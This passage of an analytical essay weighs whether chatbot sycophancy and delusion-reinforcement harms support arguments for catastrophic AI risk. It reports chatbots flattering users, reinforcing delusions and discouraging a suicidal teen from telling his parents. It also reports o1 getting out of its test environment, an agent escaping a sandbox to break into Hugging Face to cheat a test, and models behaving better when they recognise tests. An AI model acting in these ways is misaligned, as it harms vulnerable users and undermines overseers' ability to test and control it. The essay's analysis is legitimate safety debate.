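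In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories went further and demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". Their letter asked for independent audits, with auditors free to publish their findings without a company's approval. Of these measures, the letter comes closest to addressing the fault that the proxy reading describes, but it has no legal force.

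It is too early to tell whether any of these laws increased or reduced harm. Most of OpenAI's improvements for which there are figures came before California's laws took effect, during a period of lawsuits and bad publicity.

### Which models the newer cases involve

The suits filed in 2026 are weak evidence about whether the fixes worked, because many concern older models. Nelson's parents say that ChatGPT refused to advise their son on drugs until GPT-4o arrived in 2024. OpenAI replied that the version he used is no longer available. Tech Justice Law expects its three October 2026 suits to join the coordinated California proceeding, which it says is about GPT-4o's design and release. Its announcement doesn't identify the model that Mathias Habib or the other two plaintiffs used.

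Some cases do involve newer models. The suit over the 13-year-old girl who used Gemini blames a model that Google released in December 2025. The conversations behind *DelusionEval* also provide some evidence about newer models. GPT-5 wrote 10.5% of the chatbot messages in the full collection. In the passages that Moore and colleagues selected, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 wrote nearly 11% of the replies whose model is known. GPT-5 was therefore not noticeably underrepresented in those passages, although some of them show a chatbot discouraging harm. GPT-5 may also have been continuing delusions that began with GPT-4o, and much of its use may have come before the October update.

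If nearly all the harm came from GPT-4o, the consumer-safety reading would look much stronger, because one company would have released one bad product and then replaced it. The proxy reading would look stronger if similar harms kept appearing after companies had specifically trained their models to avoid them, especially if users' approval was still part of the training.

It's too early to tell from the lawsuits whether the fixes worked, because families often take months or years to find the conversations and sue. Nelson's parents sued a year after he died. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for about 15 months. By December 2026, its successors had been the main models for about 16 months and had more users. If they were just as dangerous, they should eventually account for more than half of the cases, so the fixes probably worked if they still account for only a few by the end of 2027.

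## Whether the harms support the argument for catastrophic risk

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares said that AI companies had a decent chance of eventually controlling delusion reinforcement, and that success would leave their argument intact. They would therefore not have to change their minds if few new cases appeared by the end of 2027. Their case for the proxy reading depends less on how many people chatbots harm than on why developers ended up with chatbots that reinforce delusions.

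### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It*

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training gave chatbots something other than the aims their developers intended. They point out that chatbots fed people's delusions even though they apparently knew better, and kept doing so while their developers tried hard to stop them. They reject the inference that AI will do large harms later because it does small ones today, and note that chatbots also do a lot of good, such as helping to diagnose illnesses that had baffled doctors.

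They use "knowing better" to mean that a chatbot will readily agree that it shouldn't push people towards psychosis, and can explain how to avoid doing so. Allan Brooks, who sued OpenAI over his belief in a world-changing formula, recovered partly by asking a second chatbot about it. That chatbot, which had taken no part in the earlier conversation, quickly recognised the claims as baseless. But New York Times journalists tested the second chatbot and found that it could slip into encouraging delusions too.

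This gap between stated principles and behaviour is real, but ordinary causes can explain it. Williams and colleagues found the same gap in a model they had trained only on simulated approval. Brooks's second chatbot also read the claims without hundreds of friendly messages before them, and *DelusionEval* found that delusional replies are more common when the history is longer. Still, the gap is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by what it writes about its own principles.

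Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that chatbots don't seem to plan strategically to cause psychosis. A chatbot that did might persuade an infatuated hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to talk to it, and they say ChatGPT doesn't do this. They see only local behaviour that tends to push people towards psychosis.

### Soares on a case like Adam Raine's

In a late 2025 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares applied the argument to a suicide. He described a teenager who told a chatbot that he was considering suicide and half wanted his parents to find out and talk him out of it. The chatbot seemed to advise him not to tell them. Soares named no one, but the details match the Raines' allegations.

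Mounk replied that a hidden drive isn't needed to explain the case. Developers train a chatbot both to win thumbs-up ratings and to obey certain rules, and the two can conflict when a user is suicidal. He compared the chatbot to a welfare officer who wants to help people but has to follow regulations. Such an officer may behave inconsistently, and occasionally terribly, without secretly wanting to do harm.

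Soares agreed that there was no malice. He claimed only that the chatbots had "weird desires for strange proxies", and called the thumbs-up ratings a good hypothesis for how the flattery arose. But he denied that the chatbots behaved like someone torn between two duties. If a welfare officer told a suicidal teenager to keep it between the two of them, we would suspect strange motives, even if he said the teenager wanted to hear it. A system that wanted both to please people and to help them would presumably look for replies that did some of each. Instead, Soares said, chatbots told people that they didn't need sleep and that Sam Altman would visit them at home the next day.

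Some later replies look like that kind of compromise. One of the assistants who graded conversations for Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the user's delusion in the same sentence, as if still trying to please. Another described a GPT-4o conversation full of claims to consciousness, with no protective behaviour. These are only two notes, but on Mounk's account we would expect such a change if OpenAI had given its rules more weight.

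Heavy flattery doesn't count against Mounk's view either. A policy that maximises average approval gives each user the reply that user likes best, so a man who longs to hear that he is the chosen one will be told that he is. Soares objects that heavy flattery often gets a thumbs-down, which would mean that the model flatters more than its reward favoured. Many users did complain about the April 2025 update. But among rated Claude conversations, those most likely to distort a user's view of reality got more thumbs-up than average, so deluded users may reward flattery that most people dislike.

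### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

Soares and Mounk are arguing about two ways training can fail. Developers may reward the wrong thing, which researchers often call outer misalignment, or the system may learn something other than what the reward favours, which they call inner misalignment. The proof by Marklund and colleagues concerns outer misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about inner misalignment, which they illustrate with human evolution.

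Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. It produced people who like sugar, salt and fat, which were once fairly good signs of nourishing food. With modern technology, those people make ice cream and contraceptives. Soares calls human tastes proxies of proxies, and he thinks a chatbot's flattery is to helpfulness roughly what an Oreo is to a healthy meal. When asked what a more mature system might want, he speculated that it might want puppets, something like lobotomised humans, that would engage with it in ways it preferred to real conversation.

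Some people who worry about AI risk take an intermediate view and blame the reward. They think training on feedback succeeded in producing what people respond to, including things that are bad for them. A chatbot that tells a lonely man he is a genius is much closer to what people want than the machine in the thought experiment that turns the world into paperclips. On this view, the danger is that a small gap between what people reward and what is good for them widens as optimisation gets stronger. The remedy would be to measure more accurately what is good for people and to get companies to train on that measure despite the commercial pressure.

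The evidence about approval fits this view better than Soares's. People gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to apologise, and to chatbots that left them sadder at the end of the week. A system that simply learned what such ratings favoured would flatter people and seek a relationship with them, even without any additional drive.

This makes the chatbots a better example of the proxy argument than of the version in *If Anyone Builds It*. It also makes the path to catastrophe harder to see. A system that gives people too much of what they like can do enormous damage, but it still depends on having people to please. A system that preferred Soares's puppets would not, but nothing in the chatbot cases suggests that today's systems would have that preference.

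### The consumer-safety reading in its holders' words

Most people who treat the harms as a consumer problem don't consider them minor. The advocacy group Public Citizen calls replacing human relationships with AI companions a high-risk use of the technology, especially for young people, and objects to companies marketing it as a cure for loneliness. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* criticizes companies for expanding their plans for AI companions even as the press reported deaths. One of the dead was a cognitively impaired man who fell on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to visit.

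*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for legislators by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, likewise associates the risks with design features: sycophancy, human-like presentation, prolonging conversations and weak ways of ending them. It adds that there is still little scientific evidence of a general causal link between those features and the harms.

In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari argue that concern about AI has concentrated on "subversion rather than seduction", meaning that people imagine systems that escape human control and pay too little attention to systems that charm their users. Someone could accept this claim about priorities and still believe that escape is possible.

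In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, as they have with electricity and the internet, and that doing so does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. One of Narayanan's talk slides reads "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". On this view, a company that keeps selling a flattering chatbot because customers like it is an old problem that liability law or stronger competition might solve.

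The most direct criticism of using this example is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, and, as they say at the start, critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They found six pieces of evidence for "alien drives" in the book's online material, including ChatGPT's sycophantic update and the cases of delusion and suicide, and they think none of the six supports the theory. Yet they also say that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in current systems, and give sycophancy as an example, so they accept that sycophancy is a risk but dispute the inference from it to extinction.

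### If the companies knew

The Raines' complaint contradicts Soares's claim that the creators didn't intend the behaviour. It alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's darkest thoughts, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*. If that is true, the creators successfully trained ChatGPT towards a bad goal.

Adam's father, Matthew, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that OpenAI internally flagged messages like his son's but did not tell parents or the authorities (Raine, 2025). He also cited an interview in which Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. The estimate means Altman knew many people in danger might be confiding in his product. It isn't an admission that ChatGPT caused the deaths, because about as many of its users would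 die by suicide each week if the chatbot had no effect.

OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite its own staff's doubts, but knowing about a danger is different from wanting the behaviour that creates it. Nobody there seems to have wanted a chatbot that encouraged a man to stop taking his medication. They wanted a popular chatbot and accepted a risk they hadn't measured. xAI more clearly intended its companion to be jealous, so that case should not count as evidence of misaligned training.

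Soares can also use the objection to support his own argument. When Mounk asked why people wouldn't switch off a dangerous AI, Soares answered that they were already seeing warning signs and not switching anything off. If a company keeps selling a product after being warned about it, that is decent evidence that commercial pressure can delay a response, though poor evidence that training goes astray. An argument for catastrophe needs both claims, and we would also expect such delays under the consumer-safety reading.

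### If the chatbots were copying people

Barnett and colleagues call the behaviour "distinctly human, not alien". People often flatter each other, and cult leaders tell followers they have been chosen, so a language model could have learned to do the same from human writing. The comparisons between training stages support this explanation, since most of the sycophancy in open models appeared before developers trained them on preferences.

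Yudkowsky and Soares say the behaviour is weird as well as bad. Their examples don't establish their further claim that AIs generally don't go wrong the way a person would. A friend who announced that Altman was coming to the house would be behaving very strangely, but a character in a thriller might say the same thing. Showing that a drive was alien would require behaviour that an AI couldn't have learned from people or their fiction, and the chat logs contain little of it.

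Imitation is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest, however. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs with similar morals, but that depends on which humans the AI resembles. A model that can continue any kind of text may act as a careful doctor with one user and a guru with another, depending on what each writes. Its developers wanted it to act as the doctor every time, so imitation can still produce misalignment in the broad sense, even if approval played no part.

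The dispute about evolution matters more. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection changes only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training directly adjusts all of a neural network's parameters. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so they conclude that, on the whole, "you do get what you train for".

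OpenAI's results partly support each side. GPT-5 handled conversations about delusions much better after OpenAI trained it specifically on them, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI had trained the previous version against sycophancy, and that version still did badly on delusions. Training improved the behavior it targeted but not much else. How serious this limitation is depends on whether developers can list the situations that matter.

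### The lack of a persistent goal

Most arguments for AI catastrophe involve a system that pursues some outcome for a long time and works around obstacles, including people who try to stop it. The chatbot harms provide almost no evidence that such systems exist. A chatbot that flatters a user doesn't appear to be pursuing any outcome. It doesn't keep a list of susceptible people or try to contact them again, and it stops when the user closes the app.

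Soares's reply relies on other evidence. He says that today's chatbots lack drives of their own for the same reason that they do badly at long tasks. Hoping for an AI that can run a company for months but remains a passive tool is, he says, like wanting a chess program that wins games but carelessly gives away its queen. His example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to steal secret files from several servers. The testers had forgotten to start one of them. The model got out of its test environment, started the server and added a command that made the server hand over the file. Soares says OpenAI had trained o1 mostly on mathematical puzzles.

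In a more serious incident in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. DT Next's *Loss of control*, which quotes Soares calling it "GPT's first felony", reports that the agent roamed the internet unnoticed for days before the break-in. Nobody had told it to attack another company, but it did so to get the answers and cheat on the test. Unlike a flattering chatbot, it pursued an outcome over days and overcame barriers built to contain it. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says of AI companies, "They can't even align or control their AIs today". The attack on Hugging Face supports that remark much better than the chatbot cases do. It may also have been a case of proxy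 optimisation, with a test score as the proxy, but users' approval played no evident part in it.

### Social media and gambling

Other industries have hurt a minority of their customers by giving people what they respond to. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that social media could seriously harm the mental health of children and adolescents. At least a third of adolescents said they used it almost constantly. The advisory, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarises, cites a study in which 12- to 15-year-olds who used social media for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of poor mental health outcomes, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. Unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online, and the same may be true of unhappy people and chatbots. Gambling companies also profit from people who can't stop, and a slot machine can keep someone playing even though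 it has no intelligence.

If the pursuit of engagement and profit can harm vulnerable users without advanced AI, as with slot machines, then similar harms from chatbots are weak evidence about advanced AI. An article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, attributes the chatbot harms to these same incentives: sycophancy drives engagement, engagement drives revenue, and market pressure overrides safety. The article also notes that some agreement has to stay, because a chatbot that challenged everything would be useless.

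A defender of the proxy reading can answer that social media is another example of the same failure. The software that ranks posts also learns from clicks, and before ChatGPT existed, theorists were already studying how it might change users' tastes. The argument also implies that damage stays limited while systems are weak, so civilisation's survival under recommender systems doesn't refute it.

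This answer protects the argument from refutation but doesn't support it. If weak optimisers cause limited harm whether or not strong ones would be catastrophic, then limited harm from a weak optimiser isn't evidence either way. Chatbots can do more than a news feed, because they can write a new reply for one person's particular fears instead of choosing among existing posts. Evidence that harm rises steeply with that kind of capability would support the proxy reading. So far, the newest ChatGPT models are more capable than GPT-4o but reinforce fewer delusions.

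### Whether successful fixes refute the argument

Barnett and colleagues consider this normal engineering. Cars and aeroplanes became safer because people used them, found faults and corrected them. Barnett and colleagues say models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. OpenAI's promised process for mental health follows this pattern. Georgetown Law (2025) summarises the steps as defining the problem, beginning to measure it, validating the approach, mitigating the risks, and continuing to measure and iterate.

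The supplement's claim that companies had failed to stop the behaviour is now out of date, at least for OpenAI's newer models. Yudkowsky and Soares had said such a fix wouldn't surprise them, which Barnett and colleagues see as typical of a theory that explains every result after the fact. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Sharing food is compatible with many motives, they argue, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

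The criticism is strong where Yudkowsky and Soares infer hidden drives from behaviour that has already disappeared, but weaker against their central reason for thinking fixes won't be enough. They argue that engineers have to develop every method while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that each method then has to work on the first attempt once AI could do so. They liken this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

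OpenAI was able to correct ChatGPT's faults under unusually good conditions. Users could see the flattery and post it online, OpenAI could restore an older model within days, and GPT-4o could not prevent it. Even so, more than five months passed between the April update and the October one that dealt with delusions, and families say that people died in the meantime. The success is evidence that companies can repair visible faults in systems that don't resist, but not evidence either way about faults that a system conceals. Soares reports that models increasingly recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. If that continued, the usual cycle of testing and correction would become less informative.

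Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp break between the two periods. They compare AI systems to Microsoft, which is not a simple tool that someone could switch off but also could not conquer the world. They think AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle range, where people can still observe problems and respond. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break. If progress is gradual, the chatbot episode is modestly encouraging as practice for later problems, but that practice may be of little use if capability jumps past some threshold, as it did between chimpanzees and humans.

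### What a catastrophe would also need

Even if training on approval caused many of the harms and this was a case of misalignment, the argument for catastrophic risk would need at least four more premises.

1. **Goals that hold across settings.** The system would have to pursue much the same outcome in different tasks and over long periods. The chatbots' flattery changed with the user, the length of the conversation and the system prompt.
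2. **Resistance to correction.** Retraining would have to fail, or the system would have to evade it. GPT-4o's users delayed its removal, but the model did not.
3. **Enough capability.** The system would have to defeat people who were trying to stop it. Talking a vulnerable person into a delusion is a worrying skill, but a very small part of what this would take.
4. **No chance to learn from failure.** The first serious failure would have to be irreversible, or come too quickly for anyone to react. Each death that families attribute to a chatbot is irreversible, but society could still respond to it.

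Kraus considers it unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a takeover would succeed and what would happen beforehand. He says several things could defeat a misaligned AI. Companies could have cheap models read everything a more powerful one writes, laboratories could tighten their security, and billions of other capable agents might exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents might collude with each other and leave humans out. Kraus also thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI training, because no engineer paused it to run tests and make changes. But he doesn't side with the sceptics, because he thinks even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

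The four premises are not independent, so the conclusion is more probable than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. If each had a 70% chance, multiplying would give about 24%. But a very capable system would also be better at resisting correction, and its first serious failure would be more likely to leave no chance of recovery. Soares describes his argument as having many separate routes to failure, any one of which would be enough. These are ways of losing control, so they make some of the premises more likely, but the argument still needs those premises.

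### How far the harms should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much the harms should change the odds that the catastrophe argument is sound. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the harms if the argument is sound and divided by their probability if it isn't. For example, if harms like these are 90% likely when the argument is sound and 60% likely when it isn't, they multiply the odds by 1.5.

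The evidence leaves people roughly where they were, whether they began as doubters or firm believers. Someone who began with a 5% belief in the argument had odds of 1 to 19, which the evidence raises to 1.5 to 19, or about 7.3%. Someone who began at 0.1% ends at about 0.15%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%, and a belief that strong would rise to 99.7%.

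Most of the disagreement is about the 60%. The table keeps the other figure at 90%.

| Chance of such harms if the argument is unsound | A belief of 5% becomes | A belief of 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 0.15% |
| 85% | 5.3% | 0.11% |

Barnett and colleagues might question the 90% as well, since they think the theory makes no definite predictions. But that figure can't sensibly be much lower than the other one, because commercial pressure, imitation of fiction and hundreds of millions of users would all make harms likely whether or not the argument is right.

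The argument for catastrophe could be unsound because friendly AI is easy to build, or because chatbots are flawed but developers can correct them. A low figure in the first column seems reasonable if we consider only the first possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, where they set the "alien drives" theory against the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Suppose that, if the argument is unsound, there is a one-third chance that niceness is easy, which would make the harms 10% likely, and a two-thirds chance that chatbots are flawed but correctable, which would make them 85% likely. The harms would then be 60% likely on average if the argument is unsound. For the person who began with 5% confidence in the argument, the probability that niceness is easy falls from 32% to 5%, the probability that chatbots are flawed but correctable rises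 from 63% to about 88%, and the probability that the argument is sound rises only to about 7%.

Applying the ratio to each victim would also be a mistake, because most of the known cases involve the same model. Once we know that GPT-4o tended to validate delusions, another such case adds to the harm but adds very little evidence about training. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports that people have linked at least 14 deaths to serious cases of delusional spiralling. Treating ten cases as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 58 and wrongly raise the probability from 5% to 75%.

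The fixes are evidence against the argument. Suppose that, given the harms, a large improvement within about a year was 80% likely if the argument is unsound and 60% likely if it is sound. The second figure is fairly high because Yudkowsky and Soares thought patches had a decent chance of working. The odds that the argument is sound then fall by a quarter, which lowers its probability from 7.3% to about 5.6%. Someone who thinks the fixes merely hid the problem would put the 80% and 60% figures closer together and stay nearer 7.3%.
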